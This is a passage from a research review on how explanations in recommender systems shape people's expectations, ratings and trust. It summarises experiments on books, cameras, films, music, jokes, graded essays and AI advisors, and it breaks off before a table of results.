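The fixed features left more people undecided, which might have made them look more accurate than they were, but a rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the result. If everyone who answered "no opinion" had instead given a rating that was wrong by 3 points, the fixed features would still have the smallest absolute gap, at about 1.45, compared with about 1.90 for the personalized features and 2.06 for the bar chart. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that the personalized explanations helped people to form an opinion, though not necessarily an accurate one.

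Their first two experiments, on films, had similar results. In the first, 46 people rated up to ten films each. The absolute gap was 1.14 for fixed features, 1.40 for personalized features and 1.38 for a line stating that the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 100. These gaps did not differ significantly, but participants gave the personalized explanations significantly higher scores than the others.

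In the second experiment, Tintarev and Masthoff removed the film covers, corrected errors in the genre information and cut the number of films to three. Among the 33 people whose answers they analysed, the gap was 0.96 with fixed features and 1.33 with personalized ones. Participants again preferred the personalized explanations, though neither this preference nor the difference in the gap was significant. This time the personalized explanations left more people undecided, 15.2% against 4.3%, so they don't always help people form an opinion.

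Without a cover to look at, participants in the second experiment who saw only a line about the film's place in the database had little to judge by. Seven of the twelve dropped out or clicked through in under 90 seconds, and the rest declined to give a first rating in 56% of cases. Tintarev and Masthoff had to leave this group out of their analysis.

Each of the three experiments is weak evidence on its own, since each group had only about 10 to 20 people. But the fixed features produced the smallest gap in all three, for two very different kinds of product. Participants also preferred personalized explanations in all three, although no type scored above 3.31 out of 7.

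Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that the worse judgements arose because a favourite actor's name is an unreliable guide, since the same actor may perform well in one film and poorly in the next. The judgements should not be attributed to flattery. A personalized explanation could begin by saying that the film belonged to a genre the viewer did not want to see. Whether the genre information was favourable influenced people's first ratings, but the study found no significant correlation between its tone and the explanation's effectiveness.

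Personalization can also increase acceptance. Tintarev and Masthoff cite a 2001 experiment by Giuseppe Carenini and Johanna Moore in which people were more likely to choose a house when the arguments for buying it concerned things that mattered to them, such as location. An explanation that people like and act on may therefore leave them with a less accurate idea of the item than a plainer explanation would.

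### Describing the item instead of its popularity

In the 2005 experiment, keywords gave people a better idea of a book than other readers' ratings did. For cameras, the absolute gap was smaller with the fixed features than with the ratings chart, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Fatih Gedikli, Mouzhi Ge and Dietmar Jannach found further support for describing an item's content in two studies of tag clouds, which are clusters of words about an item with the more important words shown larger.

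*Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, by Gedikli, Ge and Jannach, compared personalized and non-personalized tag clouds with an existing keyword-based explanation. Nunes and Jannach report that both kinds of cloud were more effective than the keywords. They also report that personalizing the clouds made only a modest difference to how well people judged the items, how quickly they decided and how satisfied they were.

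*How Should I Explain?* (2014), by the same three researchers, compared ten types of explanation, including both kinds of cloud and several designs from earlier work. The study followed Bilgic and Mooney's procedure, except that participants read further details about each item instead of using it. Nunes and Jannach list the clouds as more effective than explanations based on popularity or on neighbours' ratings. Participants were more satisfied with the clouds and felt they understood the system better, even though the clouds took more mental effort to read.

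Users seem willing to read a little more if they learn something about the item, which counts against the assumption that they want the simplest possible explanation. The extra effort still matters on a crowded page, where a user may give each suggestion a couple of seconds.

Users' sense that they understand the recommendation is a less reliable benefit, because a collaborative filtering system may have recommended the film without using any of the words in the word cloud.

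### Choosing which opinions to show

A description can also be selective, and Balog and colleagues measured how much this matters in their 2023 study of biased explanations. They asked 129 people which of 400 films they had seen and how much they had liked them. A combination of three recommendation algorithms then ranked the films each person had not seen.

Participants made twelve choices, each between a film from the top third of their ranking, one from the middle third and one from the bottom third. They imagined that they were travelling alone and could rent one of the films for free. In most of the choices, each film came with an explanation made up of four short opinions from reviews. A neutral explanation contained two compliments and two complaints. A biased one was split three to one or four to none, in favour of the film or against it. Only one film at a time had a biased explanation.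 The table shows how often people chose a film when its own explanation was neutral, favourable or unfavourable.

| Film's place in the person's ranking | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle third | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Bottom third | 32% | 38% | 21% |

Balog and colleagues emphasize two relative changes from the neutral condition. Complaints about the top film reduced its share by 9% (about 3 percentage points), and compliments about the bottom film increased its share by almost 19% (about 6 points). Both changes are smaller than the 7 to 9 point margin of error on each figure, so neither is convincing by itself.

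Comparing favourable with unfavourable explanations gives stronger evidence. People chose the bottom film 38% of the time when compliments outnumbered complaints and 21% of the time when complaints outnumbered compliments, and the confidence intervals for these figures don't overlap. For the other two films the intervals overlap, but the difference is 12 percentage points in the expected direction each time. The effect is more impressive because participants could weigh the explanation against each film's title, poster and synopsis, which Herlocker's participants didn't have.

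The effect of an explanation also depended on how it was presented. Half of the explanations were lists with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each opinion, and the other half were the same opinions turned into sentences by a language model. With lists, 40% chose the bottom film when the explanation was favourable and 19% when it was unfavourable, compared with 35% and 23% with sentences. For the middle film, favourable and unfavourable sentences led to almost the same result, with 39% and 40% choosing it. The groups are small, but Balog and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the weaker effect of sentences: complaints are easier to miss in flowing text than beside a thumbs-down icon.

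It is harder to say whether the biased explanations led people to make worse choices. Balog and colleagues treat the top film as the best choice, but it was only the algorithms' best guess. Without explanations, people chose it 43% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picks. Some people who chose the bottom film may have correctly judged that it suited them better, but nobody watched the films, so the experiment couldn't test this. Even with neutral explanations, the bottom film's share was higher, at 32% compared with 26% without explanations. This could be chance, though Balog and colleagues suggest that seeing both sides may encourage people to take a risk on a less obvious film.

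### Entertaining explanations

An explanation can also attract people by being enjoyable to read. *The Effect of Relational versus Anecdotal Explanations in Movie Domain Recommendations* (de la Cour and Bridge, 2024) tested this with MovieBuff, a system for learning about films and the people who make them. Such a system explicitly aims to persuade people to read on, which is fairly harmless because a dull biography wastes only a minute of their time.

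The 106 participants, all students, each picked ten films they had enjoyed. MovieBuff then recommended five more films, along with one cast or crew member for each. One group saw relational explanations, which stated the person's job, such as "Tim Allen was a voice actor in this film". The other group saw anecdotes, such as one explaining that a toolbox in the film carries the same brand name as the tools in a television show Allen starred in. For both groups, the system chose the person with the most relevant anecdote, even though the relational group never saw it.

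Participants rated the recommended people at 2.57 out of 5 on average when they read anecdotes and 2.21 when they read job descriptions. De la Cour and Bridge call this rating "recommendation quality", but the question was "How interested are you in learning more about this person?" That question measures curiosity, which the anecdotes were meant to arouse. In their statistical model of the answers, participants' interest in an explanation was associated much more strongly with how entertaining they found it (a coefficient of 0.75) than with how informative they found it (0.23).

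The anecdotes may not have caused the whole difference. The group that read them also rated the films higher, 3.65 against 3.38. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is three-quarters as large as the difference of 0.36 in the ratings of the people. If participants answered the questions in page order, they rated each film before reading the explanation. Good anecdotes in earlier rounds may have made this group more generous, or the group may have been keener on films to begin with.

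The groups were also uneven, with 61 people reading anecdotes and 45 reading job descriptions. De la Cour and Bridge suggest that more people may have abandoned the duller job descriptions. If the least interested participants left, their departure would have raised that group's average rating, and the true effect of the anecdotes would be larger than the measured effect.

The 0.36-point rise is an example of persuasion without a better recommendation, because an amusing fact about a toolbox does little to help readers judge whether the rest of Allen's biography is worth reading.

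### From expected quality to enjoyment

These experiments are strong evidence that explanations can change how good an item seems, because the researchers varied the explanation while holding the item or the method of selecting it constant. They also show that an explanation can be popular or persuasive without improving people's judgement. But participants only stated their intentions. None bought a camera or watched a film they had chosen, and people may be easier to persuade when they don't have to spend money or time.

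The second ratings are limited by what people read before giving them. Bilgic and Mooney's gap of +0.74 means that people rated books higher after seeing the histogram than after reading the Amazon page. People can learn from an Amazon page that a novel is a Victorian detective story, but not that they would be bored by page 200.

The direction of an error can depend on what substitutes for using the item. Suppose that people who read reviews of the cameras rated them one point higher, on average, than they would have after a month of taking pictures. Measured against ratings after use, the signed gap would change from −0.77 to +0.23 for the bar chart and from −0.78 to +0.22 for the fixed features, so both would have caused overestimation. The gap for the participant's own features, which seemed to cause the most underestimation, would be only −0.08. The absolute gaps could change too, but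 calculating by how much would require knowing how each person would have rated each camera after using it.

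## Experiments and field trials in which people used the item

Researchers can let participants use an item if it takes only a few minutes, so most of these experiments involve songs, short films, jokes or a single television episode. Participants then base their second rating on their own experience rather than on reviews. But what they read beforehand may still influence how they judge that experience.

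### Friends' names and unfamiliar musicians

Sharma and Cosley recruited 237 people and asked each to pick at least 30 unfamiliar musicians from those their Facebook friends liked. Participants then saw each musician's name and photograph with one of five explanations, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the musician out. The researchers defined a participant's "close friend" as the friend who had interacted with them most on Facebook in recent months or weeks, through likes, comments and posts.

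At least three days later (5.2 days on average), 175 of the participants came back and listened to a random selection of the musicians. They heard up to three songs by each and rated how much they liked the musician, again from 0 to 10. They didn't see the explanations again.

| Explanation | Willingness to try | Share of willingness ratings above 5 | Liking after listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend's name and the number of friends who like the musician | 2.71 | 23.9% | 4.63 |
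| A close friend's name | 2.52 | 20.0% | 4.57 |
| The number of all Facebook users who like the musician | 2.36 | 17.5% | 4.86 |
| The number of friends who like the musician | 2.12 | 13.7% | 4.14 |
| The name of a friend picked at random | 2.08 | 14.1% | 4.57 |

People were significantly more willing to listen when the explanation named a close friend and gave a count than when it named a random friend, but the difference was only 0.63 on an 11-point scale, or about a quarter of the standard deviation within each group. Sharma and Cosley estimate that naming a close friend instead of a random one, without a count, had an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Most musicians got a rating below 2 whatever the explanation.

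Even this small effect may not be entirely due to the explanations. Sharma and Cosley assigned musicians to explanations at random, but skipped a musician if the explanation had to name a close friend and none of the participant's close friends liked that musician. The musicians shown with a close friend's name were therefore not a random sample, and may have had more appealing names or photographs.

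Once people had heard the music, the explanation they had seen days earlier made no significant difference to their ratings. Their willingness to try a musician also poorly predicted whether they would like the songs. The correlation was only 0.17 after Sharma and Cosley adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others. If people were one standard deviation more willing to try a musician, their liking rating would be only about half a point higher on average. Bilgic and Mooney similarly found a near-zero correlation for the neighbour histogram, although their participants read about the books instead of reading them.

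### Separating curiosity from the explanation's influence

To estimate how far the explanations had influenced people, Sharma and Cosley treated the willingness ratings as a mixture of two distributions. The probability density of a rating *x* is

*h(x) = a f(x) + (1 − a) g(x)*.

The function *f(x) = αe*<sup>−*αx*</sup> describes people's own inclinations. It is highest at zero and then falls, because people reject most musicians they have never heard of. The function *g* describes the influence of the explanation and is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the less the explanation matters.

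The best-fitting value of *a* was 0.61 when the explanation showed a close friend's name with a count, and 0.74 when it showed only the number of friends. In the model, the explanation accounts for 39% of the ratings in the first case and 26% in the second.

These percentages are better for ranking the explanations than for measuring how much each one influenced ratings. Every participant saw an explanation for every musician, so the study had no ratings made without an explanation to check *f* against. If a participant gave a band an 8 because of an intriguing photograph, the model would probably attribute that rating to the explanation. The fit is also rough: with the values Sharma and Cosley report for all the ratings together, the formula implies an average of about 3.6, but the actual average was about 2.3.

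Sharma and Cosley also divided people into three groups according to the average and spread of their ratings. The 64 people in the group with the highest ratings had an *a* of only 0.08, which Sharma and Cosley interpret as heavy reliance on explanations. But a person keen to try any new music would be in the same group, even if they ignored the explanations.

The low correlation between willingness and liking is a stronger reason for Sharma and Cosley's main proposal, which is to predict the two separately. Recommender researchers usually predict how much people will like items, while advertising systems usually predict what people will click on. If willingness and liking were highly correlated, one prediction would serve both purposes. Because they aren't, Sharma and Cosley propose a recommendation rule that selects items whose predicted willingness exceeds a threshold, then ranks them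 by predicted liking. They suggest that the threshold could differ between users, and that a system could lower it when too few items pass or when the user wants more surprises.

### Willingness is not a forecast of liking

In all five rows of the table, the average liking rating is about 2 to 2.5 points higher than the average willingness rating. This difference does not by itself show that every explanation made people underestimate the musicians.

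Participants were answering different questions when they rated their willingness to check out a band and how much they liked it. A listener may think a band sounds decent and still give it a 1 for willingness, because they have plenty of other music and checking out a new band takes effort. If they later give the band a 5 for liking, they haven't necessarily changed their mind. Subtracting one rating from the other makes sense only if both are answers to the same question, such as how much the person expects to like the band and how much they did like it.

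The explanations can still be compared, because everyone answered the same question at each stage. Showing a close friend's name with a count raised willingness by 0.63 compared with showing a random friend's name, but people liked the music almost equally, with ratings of 4.63 and 4.57.

Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, asked people the same question before and after they used the recommended items. In the first study, 21 people rated five recommended songs from the titles, artists and album covers, then listened to each for at least 30 seconds and rated them again. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.59 on a five-point scale, so they had underestimated the songs. One participant had low expectations after reading an artist's name "but was positively surprised when I heard the song". Participants had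 little information before listening and were aware of it, since they reported far fewer doubts about their choices afterwards.

In the second study, another 21 people rated three short films before and after watching them, and the average rating hardly changed (−0.08). These participants had read a newspaper writer's description of each film, which they said influenced them more than the poster, genre or title. The descriptions may explain why the ratings changed so little, but Loepp and colleagues did not compare different explanations of the same items, and people may simply find it easier to predict whether they will like a film.

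The average can stay stable even if the descriptions lead people to choose poorly. When Loepp and colleagues let participants choose again after watching all three films, 62% picked a different film from the one they had originally wanted to watch. Some may have switched only because they thought they would have to watch their choice again.

### Watching the film instead of reading reviews

Tintarev and Masthoff compared explanation types in their fourth experiment, in which 48 people watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes. Participants rated a film three times: from its title alone, after seeing an explanation, and after watching it.

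One group saw only whether the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 50 short films. A second group saw the same kinds of features for every film, and a third saw features chosen to match their stated interests. Participants gave all ratings on a seven-point scale and could answer "no opinion" before watching.

| | Top-50 statement | Same kinds of features for everyone | Features matched to the participant |
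|---|---|---|---|
| "No opinion" from the title alone | 51.1% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| "No opinion" after the explanation | 28.9% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| First rating | 4.28 | 4.45 | 4.31 |
| Second rating | 4.76 | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| Signed gap | −0.41 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| Absolute gap | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| Score for the explanation before watching | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

The top-50 statement had by far the smallest absolute gap, and Tintarev and Masthoff found that its differences from the feature explanations were statistically significant or borderline. This does not mean that a website should replace its film descriptions with a line about popularity.

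The gap leaves out the 28.9% of cases in which people who saw the top-50 statement had no opinion. These were probably the films they could say least about. If they had answered in each of these cases and been wrong by 3 points, the gap for the top-50 statement would rise to 1.64, compared with 1.87 for the fixed features and 1.84 for the matched ones. It would still be the smallest, but its lead would shrink from at least 0.6 to 0.2.

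People who did answer also gave ratings close to the middle of the scale. The standard deviation of their first ratings was 0.81, compared with 1.53 for fixed features and 1.26 for matched features. Ratings near the middle keep the gap small but don't help people choose between films.

The feature explanations also did poorly. If the second ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a person who knew nothing about the films and always answered 4 would have been wrong by about 1.6 points on average in the fixed-features group and 1.7 in the matched-features group. The actual gaps, 1.78 and 1.69, were no better. The signed gap for fixed features was therefore near zero (−0.08) because large errors cancelled out.

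The choice of films was part of the problem. The matched features often included names of actors or directors that few participants recognized, and for animated films the explanation named the voice actor instead of the character. One participant had never heard of the director and said the rest of the explanation could equally have described another film. This may also be why people no longer preferred the matched features, which they had preferred in the three earlier experiments. Tintarev and Masthoff add that the database's ranking may simply be a good guide to short films.

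The explanations helped people form an opinion. Across the three groups, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 35.6% with the title alone to 15.9% with an explanation.

None of the explanations inflated expectations on average, unlike the neighbour histogram in Bilgic and Mooney's experiment. But a histogram for a recommended book is almost always favourable, while more than half of the top-50 statements were that the film was *not* in the top 50. Participants could also refuse a film they didn't want to watch, which would have removed some of the likely disappointments.

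Fixed features produced the largest gap here, but the smallest in the three earlier experiments, where people read reviews or, for the films, other material online instead of using the item. The reversal suggests that reading reviews may give the wrong answer, but it doesn't prove this, because each group had only about 45 ratings and the set of films was different.

### A month of ordinary film-going

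Researchers supplied the items that all these participants used. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl also ran a field trial in which 210 MovieLens users watched films as they normally would for a month. Some saw the site's predictions with explanations and others saw them without. The users submitted 743 reports on films they had seen, and the proportion of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

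The trial has an advantage over every laboratory experiment described so far, because people were choosing films to watch in their own time. But an effect is also harder to detect, because MovieLens users read reviews, see posters and talk to friends, so a chart on a website may change few of their decisions.

With this number of reports, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit or harm. If half of the reports came from people with explanations and about 80% of decisions were correct, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6 percentage points between the groups, and more if some users sent in many reports. The reports also could not show when people had decided against a good film.

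Although the explanations had no measurable benefit, 86% of those who answered the exit survey wanted MovieLens to keep them. Respondents may have been more enthusiastic than other users, but a large number of non-respondents would have to be unenthusiastic for users to be indifferent overall. Users apparently valued the explanations for some reason other than better choices, or believed that their choices had improved.

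### What makes people satisfied with an explanation

In *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation*, Lu and colleagues (2023) investigated why people like some explanations more than others. In the first of three sessions, 39 people, mainly students, rated and reviewed 15 films they had seen. In the second, 16 other participants ("peers") read these reviews and wrote explanations for new recommendations. In the third, the original 39 judged the peers' explanations alongside several kinds of computer-generated explanations.

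Participants rated how much they wanted to watch each film after seeing its title and poster, then after reading each explanation, and finally after reading a page of details about the film. They never watched the films, so even the last rating measures only intention. They gave that rating after reading all the explanations for the film, so it can't show the lasting effect of any one of them. The study is therefore closer to the experiments in which people read more about an item than to those in which they used it.

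A peer's explanation raised people's wish to watch a film from 3.24 to 3.70 out of 5. Telling them what share of users with similar tastes liked the film also worked well. Naming a feature without considering the person's interests ("This movie is an adventure movie") tended to make them less interested than they had been after seeing only the poster.

After reading the film's details, participants were more satisfied with the peers' explanations (3.79 out of 5) than with any other type. Satisfaction was strongly correlated with how persuasive they had found an explanation beforehand (0.71). Evidently, few people felt misled by a convincing explanation once they had read the details. But the details, like the explanation, can make a film sound better than it turns out to be.

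Lu and colleagues also asked people which attributes of a film made them want to watch it. The feature named in an explanation matched one of these attributes 90% of the time when people were satisfied with the explanation, but only 14% of the time when they were dissatisfied. Lu and colleagues call this match "information accuracy". The results show that people like to hear about the things that attract them, which is useful for writing popular explanations but of little use for predicting whether they would enjoy the film.

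Some participants were also suspicious, as Tintarev and Masthoff's participants had been about camera ratings. Among people dissatisfied with the percentage given for users with similar tastes, a third said it was too low and a sixth said it was too high to trust.

### A displayed rating changes the rating people give afterwards

So far, the second rating has been the standard for judging the first. A series of experiments gives reason to doubt that the second rating is independent. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a predicted rating acts as an anchor, a number that pulls people's later judgements towards it. A prediction such as "you would rate this show 4.5 out of 5" is about the shortest explanation a system can give of what an item is like for a particular user.

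In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy series. Most saw a predicted rating, which the researchers had randomly set at either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. They saw it before or after the episode, but always before giving their own rating. Some of those who saw it before the episode also read that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative.

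| Displayed prediction | When people saw it | Description of the system | Average rating after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Before | Ordinary | 3.48 |
| 4.5 | After | Ordinary | 3.43 |
| None | | | 3.22 |
| 4.5 | Before | In development | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | After | Ordinary | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | Before | In development | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | Before | Ordinary | 2.78 |

With the ordinary description, people who saw the high number before the episode rated it 0.70 higher than those who saw the low number. The number was arbitrary, so it contained no information about the episode. The difference was still 0.55 when people saw the number only after watching.

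When the system was described as still in development, the difference fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, not just on having a number in mind. If so, the more people trust a system, the more it would sway their opinion of what they have just watched. The conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because with about 30 people in each group, chance could quite easily account for the drop.

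The second experiment used a real recommender, which predicted how 197 people would rate television shows they hadn't seen. The researchers displayed the true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. After watching, people who had seen the raised prediction rated the shows an average of 0.40 points above the true prediction, while those who had seen the lowered one rated them 0.12 points below it. Showing the true prediction made almost no difference compared with showing none.

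In the third study, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predicted ratings that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. On average, each point of alteration moved people's ratings by 0.35 points in the same direction. The effect varied widely: some people's ratings were closely related to the alterations, while a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

These experiments go further than earlier work by Dan Cosley and colleagues, who altered the predicted ratings of films that people had seen in the past. Someone trying to remember a film from two years ago may well rely on the predicted rating, but the people in these experiments had only just finished watching or reading.

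### Why the rating gap can understate inflation

If an explanation also influences the second rating, the gap between the two ratings will be too small. Let *u* be the rating that a person would give after using the item if they had never seen the explanation. Suppose that the second rating moves from *u* towards the first rating by a fraction *k* of the distance between them:

*r*₂ = *u* + *k*(*r*₁ − *u*), so *r*₁ − *r*₂ = (1 − *k*)(*r*₁ − *u*).

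The measured gap is then only 1 − *k* times the true error. Suppose a person expects to give a film 5 stars but would have given it 3 without the explanation. If *k* is 0.35, they give it 3.7 after watching, so the measured gap is 1.3 stars, although the explanation raised their expectation 2 stars too high. If *k* were 1, they would give the film 5 stars and the explanation would look perfectly effective. The measured gap shrinks in the same way when an explanation makes people expect too little.

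The figure of 0.35 is only an illustration. It comes from the joke experiment, where it measures the effect of each point of the displayed prediction, not of expectation. As Loepp and colleagues point out, the researchers asked viewers for their opinions only after the show, so nobody knows what the viewers had expected.

Seeing a number after an episode had about the same effect on people's ratings as seeing one beforehand. A number shown afterwards can't have made them laugh during the episode, so Adomavicius and colleagues think that the influence operates when people decide on their answer. Their ratings may therefore have changed more than their enjoyment did. However, if the explanation makes people enjoy the film more, for example because they laugh more at a comedy they believe is excellent, the gap isn't too small. Bockstedt appears to take this view in Emory Business' *Online ratings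 systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020), where he describes the effect as a bias in consumers' preferences.

The problem is probably worst for explanations that contain a rating. In three later experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, found that simply placing items in a list of top recommendations caused no discernible bias in the ratings people gave. A neighbour histogram shows other people's ratings on the same scale that the viewer will use, whereas a description such as "a fast spy thriller" contains no number to influence the viewer's rating. Bilgic and Mooney's gap of +0.74 for the histogram may therefore be an underestimate. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays of a predicted rating reduced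 the bias more than numerical ones, though none of the displays they tested removed it completely.

The bias affects recommender systems as well as research on them, because most systems learn from users' ratings. If a system predicts 4.5 stars and the prediction raises the user's rating, the system will seem more accurate than it is, and will then use the inflated rating to make further predictions. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings afterwards is "very problematic", most likely because the size of the effect varies so much between users and items.

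Researchers can check whether explanations bias people's second ratings by comparing the ratings of people who saw different explanations, ideally including some who saw none. Sharma and Cosley's study came closest to a fair test, because participants listened days later, without the explanations in front of them. Their liking ratings didn't differ significantly between explanations, which Sharma and Cosley take as evidence that the influence had worn off.

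The explanations' influence may have carried over into the liking ratings, but the experiment could hardly have detected it. The most persuasive explanation raised willingness to listen by only 0.63 points compared with the least persuasive. If about a third of that had carried over, the liking ratings would have differed by 0.2 points, and chance alone could produce a difference of 0.6 or 0.7. Testing whether the influence lasts would require explanations that raise expectations much more, or several times as many listeners.

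## Whether trust falls after disappointing recommendations

Bilgic and Mooney thought that a service which oversells its items would pay for it later, when disappointed users stopped trusting it. They didn't test this in 2005. Sharma and Cosley warned of the same risk in 2013 and didn't test it either. The prediction depends on five steps:

1. A persuasive explanation makes the user expect more from an item than they otherwise would.
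2. The user tries the item and likes it less than expected.
3. The user notices this and blames the system.
4. The user trusts the system less.
5. The user accepts fewer of its later recommendations.

There is good evidence that some explanation types, such as the neighbour histogram, raise expectations too high. It is less certain that people then feel disappointed, because a displayed rating can also raise the rating they give afterwards. Even clear disappointment may not harm the system. A viewer who hated a film may blame the director, or may distrust the service but keep using it because it is already open on the television.

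The prediction also assumes that people judge a system by comparing items with their expectations. They might instead judge it by how much they enjoy the items. Suppose Ana expects to give a band 5 stars and gives it 4 after listening, while Ben expects to give a different band 2 stars and gives it 3. If people compare items with their expectations, Ana should lose trust and Ben should gain it, but if they care only about how good the music was, Ana should end up trusting her system more than Ben trusts his. In that case, overselling a band would reduce trust only if people disliked the music.

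### What a direct test would need

Researchers would have to assign explanation types at random, because people who choose a service with glowing descriptions may be more trusting to begin with. Participants would have to use the recommended items over several rounds, so that a disappointment in one round could affect what they accept in the next. Researchers would also have to measure trust through both questionnaires and behaviour, since people don't always act on the trust they report, and keep track of participants who quit, because those who stay are probably more trusting.

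Listeners' behaviour would be tricky to interpret, because a persuasive explanation raises acceptance while any loss of trust lowers it. Suppose listeners who see glowing explanations accept 50% of recommendations in the first week and 40% in the tenth, while listeners who see plain descriptions accept 35% throughout. A company that looked only at the tenth week would conclude that glowing explanations work better, although two-thirds of their advantage had disappeared. Researchers could separate the two effects by ending the study with a round in which nobody sees an explanation. If the listeners who had seen glowing explanations now accepted fewer recommendations than the others, they had probably lost trust, though they might just find titles without explanations less appealing.

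No published study appears to meet all these requirements. Herlocker's month-long field trial had a suitable setting, but it compared explanations with no explanations and looked at whether people had chosen good films. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of AI decision aids for gig drivers, reports limited work on how a recommender's design shapes its effects over repeated use. Research on wording comes from single encounters, and has found, for example, that people trust recommendations more when the text mentions similar users.

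### False predictions that users noticed

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues came close to testing the early steps by altering the predicted ratings that MovieLens users saw. innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes their experiments. In one, users rated films again while seeing some predictions that differed from their own earlier ratings. In another, users rated films they had not rated before. Some saw predictions skewed upwards or downwards, while a control group saw the system's real predictions.

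In one study, users moved their ratings towards false predictions, and some changed a negative rating to a positive one. But they were less satisfied when the predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, who co-led the research, concluded that a system that deliberately misleads users can influence them in the short term but loses their trust in the long term.

The experiments support the claim about short-term influence much better than the claim about long-term trust. Users who complain about a prediction may still accept the next one, and the article doesn't mention any follow-up on whether the misled users rejected later recommendations or left the site. The researchers also lowered some predictions, so the complaints were about inaccuracy in general, not overselling specifically.

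These users could also notice a false prediction unusually easily, because they had already seen the films and could compare the predicted rating with their own opinion. Someone choosing an unfamiliar film can't make that comparison until they have watched it, and by then they may have forgotten the prediction.

### Explaining a disappointing result

Whether disappointed people lose trust may also depend on the explanation they receive. Kizilcec studied this in *How Much Information?* (2016), using an online course where learners graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. The 103 learners in the analysis had also graded their own essays, which showed what they expected. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they received a grade more than two points below the one they gave themselves.

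Each learner saw one of three randomly assigned explanations. The shortest stated only that the grade came from the learner's peers. A longer one described how the algorithm adjusted for bias and accuracy. The most detailed version added the peers' original grades and the adjustments to them. On the same page, learners answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

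| Explanation | Trust of disappointed learners | Trust of other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The adjustment process and the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system less than other learners did, except when they saw the description of the algorithm without the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the original grades may have confused people or drawn their attention back to a result that seemed unfair. Learners did report understanding the system less well when they saw the most detailed version.

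The description of the algorithm may have helped less than the closed gap suggests. Among disappointed learners, trust was 0.70 points higher than with the shortest explanation, but among the others it was 0.48 points lower. Kizilcec doesn't think the explanations affected people who got the grade they expected. If that's right, the 0.48-point drop was due to chance, and chance could also account for much of the 0.70-point rise. Each average in the table comes from only about 17 learners.

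The learners' disappointment came from their own expectations, and the experiment didn't cover their next essay. Even so, it gives a reason not to treat steady trust as proof of a good system. Learners couldn't check whether the algorithm had made their grades more accurate, so if the description restored their trust, it did so without evidence that the system deserved it. A film service might likewise reassure a disappointed viewer by describing how it chooses films, without choosing better ones.

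### People who saw an algorithm fail

A loss of trust does a company little harm unless people act on it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their payment would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

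This is good evidence that visible errors can reduce both trust and reliance, but it doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as if it showed this, and argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and turn against them after seeing mistakes.

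Recommender users may be more forgiving than the participants in the 2015 study because they can usually ignore a suggestion and pick something else. The participants had to tie their payment to the forecasts of either the algorithm or the human. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

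None of these forecasting experiments tested explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment that did, though not with a recommender. People did a series of tasks with AI advice, and some of the explanations were misleading. Their trust declined gradually over the series. It was lower after longer runs of misleading explanations (a correlation of −0.28) and higher after longer runs of correct ones (0.32). These modest correlations suggest that repeated misleading explanations can reduce trust in a system, and that trust can recover.

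### Advisors that were always wrong

Trust can also survive a long series of errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop following a bad advisor. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers.

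The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, the advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomized whether participants learned the correct answers, and it used a harder test of persuasion. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. The table shows how often people switched after talking to a language model.

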